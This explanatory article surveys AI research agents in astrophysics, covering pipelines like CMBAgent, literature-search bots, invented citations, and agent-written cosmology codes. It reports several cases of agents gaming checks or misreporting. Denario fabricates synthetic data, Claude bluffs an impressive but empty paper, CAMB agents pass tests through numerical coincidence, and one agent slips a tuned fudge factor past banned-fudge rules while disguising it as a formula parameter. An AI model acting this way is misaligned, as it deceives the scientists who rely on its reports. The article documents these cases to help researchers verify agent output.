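# AI agents in astrophysics research: what they can do, what they fabricate and how to check them

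## What an AI research agent is and why astrophysics suits it

An AI research agent is a language model that can work on a scientific problem by searching papers, writing and running code, reading the output and choosing its next step. Alyssa Goodman, an astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to separate the motion of a distant galaxy's spiral arms from patterns that the spin and geometry of our own Galaxy leave in the data. Her group had been stuck on the problem for years. Sokol reported in *The Last Astronomers* (2026) that ChatGPT solved it in a few minutes and that the group began to plan several papers on the resulting map. The claim that ChatGPT solved the problem was Goodman's own, and she made it before those papers existed.

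### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text, one likely word fragment at a time. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it call tools. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads before continuing. Ciucă's slides for astronomers, *Cosmic Co-Discovery with AI*, describe this loop as plan, act, observe, revise.

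In *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*, Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025) describe a small request that shows how this works. They asked CMBAgent, a system of cooperating agents for cosmology, to plot the power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The temperature of this radiation varies slightly across the sky, and the spectrum gives the strength of the variation at each angular scale. Scales are labelled by a number ℓ, with larger ℓ corresponding to smaller patches of sky. The request specified CAMB, a public program that calculates the spectrum for a given set of cosmological parameters, and the customary scaled quantity D_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)C_ℓ/2π, where C_ℓ is the raw strength.

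Planning agents split the task into steps, and coding agents wrote and ran a script that called CAMB and plotted the result. A model that can read images compared the plot with a list of expected features that the system had generated from the request. According to the list, the first peak should be near ℓ = 220 at about 5,600 μK² (millionths of a degree, squared), but the plotted peak was near ℓ = 900 and orders of magnitude too high. A debugging agent received this result and the code, and traced the error to line 29. The CAMB function returns D_ℓ, which already includes the factor ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, and the script had multiplied by it again. That factor is about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and about 129,000 at ℓ = 900, so the extra multiplication raised the whole curve and moved its highest point to larger ℓ. The coding agents corrected the line, the new plot matched the list, and the run continued.

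The repair depended on comparing the plot with textbook values for the height and position of that peak. A model can still write a list of expectations for a quantity that nobody has measured, but there are no textbook values to check them against.

The loop also depends on which tools the agent can access. In *MAASAI*, Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues (2026) asked two systems to find the sources in a radio image and then look each one up in SIMBAD, a public database of astronomical objects. Their own system, MAASAI, has a ready-made tool for each step. It found 201 sources and candidate counterparts for 10 of them. GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, wrote its own Python code and found 138 source components with a different program. It could not connect to SIMBAD and reported the matches as unavailable. Because the connection failed, this part of the comparison doesn't measure either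 system's knowledge of astronomy.

### Coding agents, research pipelines and the human's share

Many scientists use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which are general-purpose agents with access to files and a command line. Ciucă says she first puts the project's location, description and memory into a file for the agent, then moves on to planning, verifies the work with tests, and follows along in notebooks, documents that show code next to its output. *ArgoLOOM* (Bakshi, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower system, a single agent that uses GPT-4o by default. It discusses a physics question with the user and then runs CLASS, an open program with much the same purpose as CAMB.

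A research pipeline divides the work among agents in advance. In CMBAgent, a planner drafts the steps, a plan reviewer criticises the draft, a control agent assigns the steps, and four agents write the code, run it and handle errors. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, and several agents may run on the same model. Denario, a pipeline that also drafts and reviews papers, uses CMBAgent for its analysis. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) divides the work among six roles and uses models from different companies for the coder and the code reviewer, because language models tend to favour their own output.

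Separate roles make sense if the critic can judge the result without relying on how it was produced. In the CMBAgent example, the judge saw the figure but not the code. More criticism does not always help, though. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) generally allows only one round of plan review, because more rounds often made the plans overly complex and ineffective.

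The number of agents does not determine how much a human intervenes. In a supervised run, a scientist inspects intermediate results and redirects the agent. Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude this way for two weeks to produce a theoretical paper. In an end-to-end run, the system goes from a question or dataset to a finished report without human correction. Many runs fall in between. MAASAI can ask the user to approve its interpretation of a request before it starts work, and in one 12-hour run of Zhou's pipeline, the lead agent contacted a human 11 times, mostly about the design of new tools.

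Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, turn this into a scale. An "automated research assistant" carries out predefined stages of a project based on a human's hypothesis. An "autonomous scientific partner" forms, tests and revises its own hypotheses, while a human sets broad directions and evaluates the discoveries. The scale measures how much a system does alone, not whether its results are correct.

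Supervising an agent is of little use unless the supervisor checks the physics. The developers of CAMB supervised agents that tuned the program's precision against an automatic accuracy test. According to *CAMB v2* (2026), the agents were consistently good at finding a small change that made the test pass but much less reliable at finding the right one, since a patch could meet the tolerances through a numerical coincidence. A supervisor who looked only at the test result would have accepted such a patch.

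The distinction also affects what a published result can show. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, did not test CMBAgent's human-in-the-loop mode because user feedback would have made the trials hard to reproduce. Their scores therefore measure CMBAgent working alone, and a scientist who watches the intermediate plots may get better results from the same system. Conversely, Schwartz's paper does not show that Claude could have produced it without him.

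### Why astrophysics is exposed

After a telescope delivers its data, astronomers do most of their work on a computer. Astrophysics is, in Sokol's words, "already mostly data science and math", so an agent with a command line can attempt a large part of the job. Laboratory fields are harder for an agent to work in. The robot scientist Adam, an early attempt to automate research in functional genomics, needed robotics to run its experiments.

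Astronomical observations, by contrast, often sit in public archives. NASA's archive for high-energy astrophysics, HEASARC, supplies X-ray data and the software to analyse them. Zhou's pipeline retrieved two observations from it, wrote the analysis tools it lacked and repeated a published measurement in seven hours, for US$55 in model fees. Open programs such as CAMB and CLASS cover much of the theoretical side by turning a mathematical model of the universe into numbers that an agent can plot or compare.

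Astrophysics also has plenty of work for agents. Radio surveys now produce catalogues with millions of sources, and Riggi and colleagues point out that the specialised software for such data often requires considerable technical expertise. Several groups hope that agents can take over the work of linking data, software and literature. *AstroGenesis* (2026) presents a pipeline that combines literature search, archive data and physical modelling for blazars, galaxies whose central black hole fires a jet almost directly at Earth. Its developers call it a first step and say it does not replace scientific judgment.

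Another reason Rawat and Flek chose astrophysics is that it has well-defined physical models, established numerical tools and reference solutions from simulation and observation, so a tester can tell whether the agent's answer is right. But a new question has no reference solution, and the answer to an old one may have leaked into the model's training data, a problem Ciucă lists among her worries about benchmarks.

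The advantages have limits even where the data and the mathematics look favourable. Two long observations needed for one of Zhou's requests were still proprietary, and the pipeline reported no measurement for them. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AstroAI group at Goodman's institute, had a well-posed, purely mathematical problem. She asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of spacetime around a rotating black hole in Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity, an alternative to Einstein's theory, but neither could find one.

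### Fabrication, bluff and silent error

Claude instead gave Garraffo a bluff, which is a claim to have checked, derived or completed something when the agent has not done so. Claude reported an interesting result, then wrote it up as an entire, impressive-looking paper. According to Sokol, when Garraffo read the paper, she found existing ideas restated in complicated ways.

An agent fabricates when it presents data, results or references as real although no observation, calculation or source produced them. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues saw cases in which Denario could not read a data file and created synthetic data so that it could continue. They now usually tell it not to use dummy data. Astronomers routinely make synthetic data to test whether an analysis recovers a known signal, but such data become fabrication when a report presents them as measurements. GPT-5.5's output, by contrast,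 stated that it had no SIMBAD matches, so the result was incomplete but accurately labelled.

A silent error is a wrong result from code that runs normally and gives no warning. Rawat and Flek gave CMBAgent 14 calculations to do with CAMB. In most attempts at one of them, the agent left out a setting called `raw_cl=True`, which changed the amplitude of the curve by a factor of about 100,000. The plotting example involved the same scaling convention, but there the script applied the factor twice. The agent had access to CAMB's documentation in these attempts, but the documentation does not specify which unit convention to use for that task.

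None of the three words implies intent. "Bluff" here means only that the text reports a step that is missing from the run, not that the model knew the truth and hid it. An astronomer can identify a bluff from the record of the run without settling what, if anything, the model knew.

### Sigma, posterior and degeneracy

Astronomers state a measurement as a value with an uncertainty, and they call one standard uncertainty sigma (σ). If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 68% of measurements fall within 1σ of the true value, 95% within 2σ and 99.7% within 3σ. To compare two measurements a and b, one divides their difference by the combined uncertainty:

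z = (a − b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)

Zhou's pipeline found that 3.46 ± 0.17% of the X-rays from the black hole system Cygnus X-1 are polarized. The published value is 3.95 ± 0.17%, so the pipeline's result is 12% lower, a gap of about 2σ. In one of Rawat and Flek's tests, the agent obtained about 1.05 for a ratio with a published value of 1.019 ± 0.008. That is only 3% too high, but the published uncertainty is so small that the gap is roughly 4σ.

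The formula assumes that the two measurements are independent, but both values for Cygnus X-1 come from the same observations and share much of their noise. Chance is therefore a less plausible explanation for a 2σ gap than it would be if the values came from separate datasets. A companion study traced the difference to how the analysis weights individual X-ray events.

Many analyses produce a posterior instead of a single value. A posterior is a range of parameter values with their probabilities, calculated by combining the data with a prior (the assumptions made beforehand). If the data carry no information about a parameter, its posterior is the same as the prior.

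This can happen because of a degeneracy, meaning that different parameter combinations fit the data equally well. Exploding stars of one type, Type Ia supernovae, all have nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness indicates their distance. Their predicted distances depend on the expansion rate of the universe, H₀. Raising H₀ by 10% reduces every predicted distance, which makes the supernovae look 0.21 magnitudes brighter. Assuming that all supernovae are truly 0.21 magnitudes fainter exactly cancels this change. Supernova data therefore cannot determine H₀ without a separate measurement of the true brightness.

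Rawat and Flek gave CMBAgent this problem. The four attempts that finished recovered the share of dark energy well. They also reported a value for H₀, but according to Rawat and Flek its posterior only reflected the prior, a flat range from 50 to 90. Rawat and Flek count the free H₀ as a departure from the task, although their printed prompt asks for it as one of two free parameters. The agent can still be criticized for presenting the H₀ value as a measurement without any warning.

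### Model generations

A recent study may have tested an older model. Rawat and Flek published in April 2026, but they ran their calculation tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024.

| Models | Released | Study and use | Study published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Bakshi and colleagues, default agent; Gandhi and colleagues, criteria for judging plots | October and November 2025 |
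| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Rawat and Flek, calculations with CAMB | April 2026 |
| o3-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | first half of 2025 | Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, main choices for coding | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Schwartz, theoretical calculation | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Riggi and colleagues, comparison with MAASAI | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5; GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 2026 | Zhou, X-ray analysis | November 2026 |

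An agent's performance also depends on the software and documentation available to the model. Rawat and Flek found that GPT-4o-mini scored about 0 out of 1 on its own, 0.15 inside CMBAgent, and 0.85 when CMBAgent could also look things up in CAMB's documentation. A failure from 2024 or 2025 may therefore reflect missing documentation as much as an old model, and a newer model can still fail without the documentation or data it needs.

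## Finding a question and searching the literature

Before astronomers analyse data, they need to know what others have measured and which open question is worth studying. Agents now help with both. The literature search is easier to check than the choice of question, because a reader can look up each cited paper to see whether it exists and supports the statement.

### From query to citation

Most astronomers rely on two collections, NASA's Astrophysics Data System (ADS) and arXiv. ADS holds over 15 million items, including nearly all the literature astronomers use. Physicists and astronomers post their papers on arXiv, often before a journal publishes them. An agent turns a request into a query, retrieves papers, reads some part of them and combines what it has read into an answer with citations.

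Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *From Queries to Criteria*, built a simple system of this kind for staff at the Space Telescope Science Institute. Their bot used a small model to convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compared the question's embedding q with the embedding d of each of 300,000 astrophysics papers from arXiv, using the cosine of the angle between them:

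cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The bot gave GPT-4o the abstracts and conclusions of the five papers with the highest values, and GPT-4o wrote an answer with citations.

Each step can lose or distort information. One participant recalled a question about the typical radius of a cluster of 10¹⁵ solar masses. An astronomer would know that this means a cluster of galaxies, since no star cluster is nearly that massive, but the bot gave no answer until the user worded the question more carefully. The paper collection ended in July 2023 and the trial began in late May 2024, so retrieval missed about ten months of new work. It also left out anything ranked sixth or lower. GPT-4o never received the methods sections or tables, where authors often put their caveats and exact values.

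The last two steps can fail even if retrieval works. A summary may cite a paper for a detection when the paper reports only an upper limit. One astronomer told Hyk and colleagues that incorrectly summarizing a relevant paper is "in some ways more insidious".

### How astronomers judged the bot

Thirty-five people sent the bot 368 queries in four weeks and could rate any answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table shows the share of answers with a net negative or positive rating for five of the nine query types. Many answers received no rating.

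| Type of query | Share of queries | Net negative | Net positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| Summary, synthesis or speculation across papers | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Papers on a topic | 14% | 49% | 8% |
| Broad description of a subject | 13% | 6% | 52% |
| A specific paper or author | 2% | 56% | 0% |

The bot did worst when users asked it to find papers. Hyk and colleagues had not designed it for that, because ADS already does it, but users kept asking.

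Nine of the 11 astronomers interviewed said they had asked the bot about things they already knew, mainly in their own specialty. Such users can spot wrong answers that a student new to the field might miss. Eight commented on how the bot qualified its answers, and some found it just as confident when it was wrong. One tested whether it would pick up an April Fool's paper about the star Wolf 359, since arXiv keeps such jokes alongside ordinary research. The astronomers wanted relevant and recent citations but disagreed about obscure ones. One complained about them, while another enjoyed finding papers they had never read.

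The participants were volunteers with PhDs at a single institute, and the system dates from 2024. There is little later evidence about real users. Huang (2026), in *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists*, found that cautious use of AI helped with extracting and summarizing information, but the experiment used small language models in place of human researchers.

### Invented references

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes two errors a model can make when it writes a reference from memory. It may invent a paper, or it may cite a real one with the wrong authors, title, year or journal. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented about 20% to 91% of the references they supplied, depending on the model and the task.

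Software can prevent most of this. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes systems in which the model writes only an identifier for each retrieved paper. Ordinary code then checks the identifier against the database and inserts the full reference. Tay also tested 100 references from search-based tools and concluded that such tools almost never invent papers. They still copy small errors from the database and cite real papers for claims those papers do not support.

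Invented references still reach the literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by searching for their titles in scholarly databases. Some genuine titles always fail to match, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess on arXiv was 0.39%, or about one reference in 256. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, so an otherwise sound reference list may contain one.

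A separate audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues found the same trend. They identified an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 by early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

Neither audit gives a headline figure for astronomy. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method works poorly in fields whose reference lists omit titles, and many astronomy papers list only authors, year, journal, volume and page. The arXiv average is therefore a weak guide to the rate in astronomy.

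It is also unclear which tools are responsible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may reflect the spread of AI search and research agents, which is hard to reconcile with Tay's result. Zhao and colleagues' data don't record how an author obtained a reference. An agent could also find a paper through a search and later write its bibliography entry from memory.

Most invented references get through both arXiv moderation and journal publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions pass moderation. They also followed preprints from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. arXiv can now ban authors for a year on clear evidence that they did not check machine-written text, and Tay lists invented references as one example of such evidence.

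### A source for every statement

Linking each statement to a real source prevents invented references, but the statement can still be false. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives the system a dataset and an objective. It then alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers in an average run. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code that produced the result.

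The developers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports, using their own analysis or literature search and without seeing the paper or code that Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The table includes counts calculated from the published percentages, and applies the same rates and mix of statements to a report with 50 statements.

| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate | Expected in a report of 50 | Of these, expected false |
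|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 27 | 4 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 14 | 2 or 3 |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 9 | 4 |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 50 | about 10 |

A reader should therefore expect about ten of the 50 statements in such a report to be false, even though each has a source attached. Roughly four of those errors would be among the nine synthesis statements, so they are the best place to start checking. The evaluators also said that Kosmos tends to state its conclusions too strongly.

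The estimate is rough, because a sample of 102 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 71% to 86%, or between 7 and 15 false statements out of 50. All the discoveries Mitchener and colleagues present come from biology, medicine and materials science, so the rate in astronomy could be different. The test also did not measure how often a source supported its statement. The evaluators worked without the cited sources, so they would have counted a true statement with an irrelevant citation as accurate.

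### What agents propose

Several systems now use the literature to suggest research questions, and Denario has a stage for generating ideas. *AstroGenesis* looks for unresolved disagreements between papers, unexplained behaviour in a source's data, and methods nobody has yet applied to that source.

*AstroAgents* (Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues, 2025) presents an early example with ratings, a system that proposes hypotheses from mass spectrometry, which identifies the molecules in a sample by their masses. Several "scientist" agents each study a different group of compounds, and another agent merges their hypotheses and removes duplicates. A literature agent searches the database Semantic Scholar for papers on each hypothesis, and a critic reviews the hypotheses alongside those papers. The criticism goes back to the agent that analyses the data, and the cycle repeats.

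In the evaluation that Saeedi and colleagues report, 36% of the hypotheses were rated plausible, and 66% of those were also rated novel. Out of 100 hypotheses, about 64 would be implausible, 12 plausible but already known, and 24 both plausible and new. That is a useful yield if an expert can reject the other 76 quickly. Any of the 24 could still be false, or not important enough to justify laboratory time. Some may not be new either, because an old idea looks new if the literature search misses the paper that proposed it.

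Replacing the expert with another model doesn't solve the problem, because the shortlist can then depend on which model does the scoring. In *EO-Agents* (2026), a study of ideas for Earth observation, a GPT model and a Claude model scored the same 200 new combinations on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT gave 49 of them at least 4 for plausibility and at least 3 for novelty, while Claude did so for only 18. The gap came mainly from the novelty scores, which varied less for Claude.

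### Do models lack taste?

After supervising Claude through his calculation, Schwartz concluded that language models are "profoundly creative" but lack taste, the ability to judge which research directions are promising before anyone has explored them. If he is right, agents can produce many ideas, but a physicist still has to choose among them.

His own project can't settle this, because he chose the problem himself and deliberately picked one he knew how to solve. But he also points out that physicists still had to direct the models in the other projects he knew of, including work by Mario Krenn, who develops tools that generate research ideas, and a paper by Steve Hsu in which AI played a central role. Goodman, too, brought ChatGPT a question her group had been working on for years.

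The academic groups that worked with Kosmos rated its valuable findings as moderately to completely novel, so it can find things that specialists value. But those scientists had supplied the objectives and datasets, and the direction of a run depended on how they worded the objective. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They, too, say it needs to improve its "scientific taste", and they expect that training could help.

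The evidence lacks a comparison with people. Saeedi and colleagues' 24% would mean something different if astrobiologists' own first ideas scored 20% under the same rules than if they scored 80%. Experienced physicists also often choose badly, and Schwartz says that most of the ambitious problems he now tries with AI fail. A direct test would have models and experts rank the same proposals in advance, then compare both rankings with how the projects turned out. Until someone runs that test, Schwartz's claim remains an expert's reasonable judgment about the models of December 2025, and it may not hold for later ones.

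### Checking a machine-written literature review

Schwartz thinks Claude is very good at combining results from several papers, but he still tells users to have it check the authors, titles and journals in the bibliography one by one. A scientist should then repeat that check without the model.

1. Before reading the review, write down five or ten papers that it must include, among them at least one that disagrees with the majority. If any are missing, the search was too narrow. Ask which databases the agent searched and where its coverage ends, then use ADS to look for newer papers that cite the most important ones.
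2. Look up every reference in ADS or at the journal and compare the authors, title, year and page with the entry. Open the paper itself. A Google Scholar entry is not enough, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for papers that cannot be traced.
3. For each claim, find the passage in the cited paper that supports it and copy it next to the claim. Check that the paper obtained the result itself instead of quoting someone else, and that the review has kept its uncertainty, sample and conditions. Numbers that the agent calculated also need a record of the data and code behind them.
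4. Read every sentence that combines several papers, starting with those that claim a consensus, a trend or a gap in the literature. For a claimed gap, run a new search with different words.
5. If there is no time to check everything, check all the statements that the project depends on and a random sample of the rest. A small clean sample proves little: if 10 of 50 statements are false, a random sample of ten will miss all of them about 8% of the time. If the sample does contain a false statement, check the whole review.

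## Writing and rewriting scientific code

Agents do their strongest work on code that has a test oracle, which is what programmers call a source of right answers. If a trusted program already does the same calculation, an agent can run both programs on the same input and compare the numbers. Where they differ, it can compare intermediate steps to find the cause, change the code and try again, hundreds of times if necessary, without waiting for a person. This is much quicker than checking a machine-written literature review, which a person has to do claim by claim.

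### Rebuilding a cosmology code in a few days

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a new version of CLASS. He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. CLASS predicts the cosmic microwave background by solving coupled equations for photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter in the early universe.

The new version was to be differentiable, meaning that it would return each prediction along with how quickly that prediction changes with each cosmological parameter. A fitting program can use these gradients to decide which parameter values to try next, so it often needs fewer predictions. Mishra-Sharma chose JAX, a Python library that computes gradients automatically and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Research groups had already written differentiable solvers, such as the one in *ABCMB* (2026), and he estimates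 that such codes take months to years of work. He knew the subject only in general terms and could not have written one himself in a reasonable time.

Mishra-Sharma and Claude worked out a plan, kept in `CLAUDE.md`, to match every feature of CLASS and agree with it to 0.1% in the main outputs. He considered this a good target because CLASS and CAMB typically agree with each other to about that level. Claude used a second file, `CHANGELOG.md`, as its memory between sessions, listing finished tasks, accuracy so far and failed attempts, such as a numerical method that could not handle the equations and the method that replaced it. Without a record of failures, an agent repeats them in later sessions. Claude also wrote tests that compared its code with CLASS, and was instructed to run them before saving any change.

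After a few days, the new solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its outputs, short of the 0.1% target. Mishra-Sharma calls the solver "not production-grade" because it does not match CLASS well enough in some regimes.

For a while the agent tested its code with only one set of cosmological parameters, which hides many bugs. For instance, if space is flat in the test case, the code can pass even when its curvature term has the wrong sign. The agent also confused gauge conventions, which are choices of coordinates for describing small variations in density. It spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

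Mishra-Sharma concludes that agents can compress months or even years of a researcher's work into days. This comparison favors the agent, because its solver is not yet up to production standard and nobody knows how long it would take to get it there. The evidence also comes from the company that sells the model, Claude, which reconstructed the accuracy history he published.

### Right numbers from a wrong formula

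*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar project under closer supervision. Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, worked with Claude Code over 12 days and 57 sessions to produce CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of JAX code that predict how galaxies cluster. It builds on CLAX, a code that Nguyen and Mishra-Sharma collaborated on. Before the agent wrote each function, it had tests based on the output of the reference code, an established C program called CLASS-PT.

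Nguyen documented 15 issues. The agent resolved ten alone, including a grid with the wrong spacing, a matrix stored in the wrong order and incomplete matrices. These errors produced clear numerical differences, which the agent traced by comparing intermediate values with the reference. Nguyen sped up the work on two more by noticing that certain quantities had the wrong size. The last three needed a physicist and took up most of the project.

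The longest delay concerned direction. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion also changes the redshift. Clustering therefore looks different along the line of sight and across it. This affects the baryon acoustic oscillations, a faint ripple in galaxy clustering left by sound waves in the early universe. Large-scale flows of matter smear the ripple, which reduces it by a factor e^(−k²Σ²), where k is larger for smaller scales and

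Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) σ_BAO²

μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, f is the rate at which structure grows, and the two σ² terms measure the size of the flows. Σ² equals σ_v² across the line of sight (μ = 0) and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it (μ = 1). For f = 0.7, roughly the value at the redshift Nguyen tested, the second value is almost three times the first.

The agent had built the code on the assumption that Σ² is the same in every direction. For 33 sessions it adjusted coefficients within that structure. Six of the nine output spectra stayed wrong by 8% to 86%, and a change that improved one made another worse. When Nguyen asked it in general terms to reconsider the structure, the agent defended its design. It rebuilt the calculation only after Nguyen named the missing physics, smearing that depends on direction. The rebuild took one session and reduced the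 errors to between 1% and 2%. The agent had seen the relevant part of CLASS-PT at the start and had chosen a simpler part to copy.

Nguyen counts this among the problems the tests could not detect, although the tests had been failing the whole time. They showed that the code was wrong but not why, and the agent kept looking for the cause in the coefficients.

The next error did pass the tests. Two spectra were still off by 1% to 2%, so the agent multiplied a correction term by a new factor, α, and searched for the value that gave the best match. With α = 0.27, all nine spectra came within 1% of the reference, and the agent saved the change. The project's written rules banned fudge factors, but the agent had presented α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

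Nguyen asked what α stood for. It did not appear in CLASS-PT or follow from any derivation. Setting it to zero brought the errors back above 1%, which showed that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. One part of the calculation still used the smearing that ignores direction. After a three-line correction, all nine spectra passed without a tuned number. The false fix had been in place for 50 minutes. The protocol had included tests at other cosmological parameters from the beginning, but those tests did not catch it. The developers of CAMB had the same problem when their agents found patches that passed an accuracy test by numerical coincidence.

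From this, Nguyen argues that the supervision protocol mattered more than the model's capability. The study can't separate the two, because Nguyen did not repeat the project with another model or supervisor. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study also can't show how often a supervisor's advice would have made things worse. The case does show that a wrong formula can pass a test, and that asking where a number comes from can expose the error.

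Even a correct match with the reference program has limits, because that program makes approximations too. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) compares a separate calculation with CLASS-PT. The two agreed better once they used the same method to isolate the ripple and the same approximation for its smearing, and after corrections for three further "subtleties" in CLASS-PT. CLAX-PT's agreement with CLASS-PT to about 1% therefore means that it reproduces that program, including its approximations.

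### What documentation adds

Both projects let the agent consult the reference while it worked. Astronomers more often want an agent to run an existing program correctly for a calculation whose answer they don't have. Rawat and Flek tested this with 14 CAMB tasks, alongside four data-fitting problems. They used the reference curves only for scoring. Three systems attempted each CAMB task ten times, 420 runs in total.

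A run scored zero if it produced no valid output file. Otherwise, its score was the accuracy of the CAMB settings multiplied by the accuracy of the curve, each between 0 and 1.

| System | Runs with valid output | Mean score | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone, one reply | 9% | about 0 | Code produced no valid output |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 | Code ran but gave the wrong curve |
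| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 | Wrong form of output in two tasks |

Documentation therefore raised CMBAgent's score almost sixfold, from 0.15 to 0.85. The abstract gives the same factor but mistakenly compares 0.85 with "≈ 0 without context", which is the bare model's score. The bare model also had only one reply to write its program, while CMBAgent had up to 50 rounds, so the increase from about 0 to 0.15 does not measure the effect of any single feature.

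According to the study's conclusion, all three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. The experiment's description confirms this only for the bare model and refers to CMBAgent's "default configuration" for the other two. Either way, the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do with CAMB.

CMBAgent failed two tasks even with the documentation, and neither failure produced an error message. In Task 10, where it scored 0.09, most runs omitted `raw_cl=True`, so CAMB returned D_ℓ instead of C_ℓ. The two differ by a factor of 100,000 near ℓ = 790. Every run also left out the contribution of gravitational waves to one type of polarization.

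Task 14 concerned delensing, the removal of distortions that the gravity of intervening matter adds to the microwave background. The agent correctly calculated how well delensing works at each angular scale, then replaced the whole curve with its average. Half the weight in the accuracy score for a curve comes from a measure called the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 Cov(a, r) / [Var(a) + Var(r) + (ā − r̄)²]

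Here a is the agent's curve, r is the reference, and ā and r̄ are their averages. A constant has zero covariance with any curve, so its CCC is zero. The agent scored 0.02 on the task, although it had the right answer one step earlier.

CAMB's documentation doesn't specify the units or the processing that these two tasks required. A user who knows what the result should look like can describe it in the request, for example "C_ℓ, not D_ℓ, with one value for each ℓ". A strict standard for correctness also helps. Rawat and Flek classified a run as correct if its settings and its curve each scored at least 0.5, which is far looser than the 0.1% agreement cosmologists expect between CLASS and CAMB.

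Newer models get programs running more reliably but still make errors of this kind. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested agents on scientific software that included OpenFOAM, a program for simulating fluids. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 always got the solver to run, and all eight of their failures came after that. Across all the models tested, the most common error in runs that computed a solution was a setting that contradicted the task (20 runs). In four other runs, the agent submitted a formula or a calculation of its own instead of the simulation.

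More documentation may not help every model as much as it helped CMBAgent. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) gave agents repair tasks from scientific software. For 91 of the tasks, it compared attempts with and without extra scientific information and found that the effect depended on the model.

A worked example can help an agent more than a manual. In *FUSION* (2026), a general-purpose assistant prepared the input for a nuclear-physics program and used the wrong convention for the size of a nucleus, which made every radius 22% too large. The program still printed a smooth, plausible curve. The FUSION agent instead starts from an input file that is known to work, changes only what the new calculation needs and must pass a numerical check before it reports a result.

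### Improving an algorithm against a score

An agent can also try to improve on an existing program if its attempts can be scored. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) did this for three problems in cosmology. Their system starts from a human-written algorithm and uses a language model to change the code. It then tunes the new version's numerical parameters, scores it on a simulation and keeps a varied set of good versions as starting points for further changes. The whole project took 2,126 such steps and cost a few hundred dollars in model fees. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) presents a similar system, CMBEvolve, for tasks with an explicit score.

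Simulations supply the right answer because their creators know exactly what went in. One of the problems is to recover the early distribution of matter from the distribution today, which sharpens measurements of the acoustic ripple. The score is the correlation between the recovered field and the true one at each scale k, averaged over the relevant scales:

r(k) = P_rec,true(k) / √[P_rec(k) P_true(k)]

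The numerator measures how much the two fields vary together, and the denominator normalizes for the strength of each. A perfect recovery gives r = 1.

| Problem | Starting algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early matter distribution | Standard reconstruction | r = 0.752 | r = 0.924 |
| Early matter distribution | Iterative reconstruction | r = 0.933 | r = 0.959 |
| Large-scale structure hidden by radio foregrounds | Tidal reconstruction | r = 0.743 | r = 0.971 |
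| Effect of hot gas on the microwave background | Simplified Lagrangian Deep Learning | error = 0.613 | error = 0.230 |

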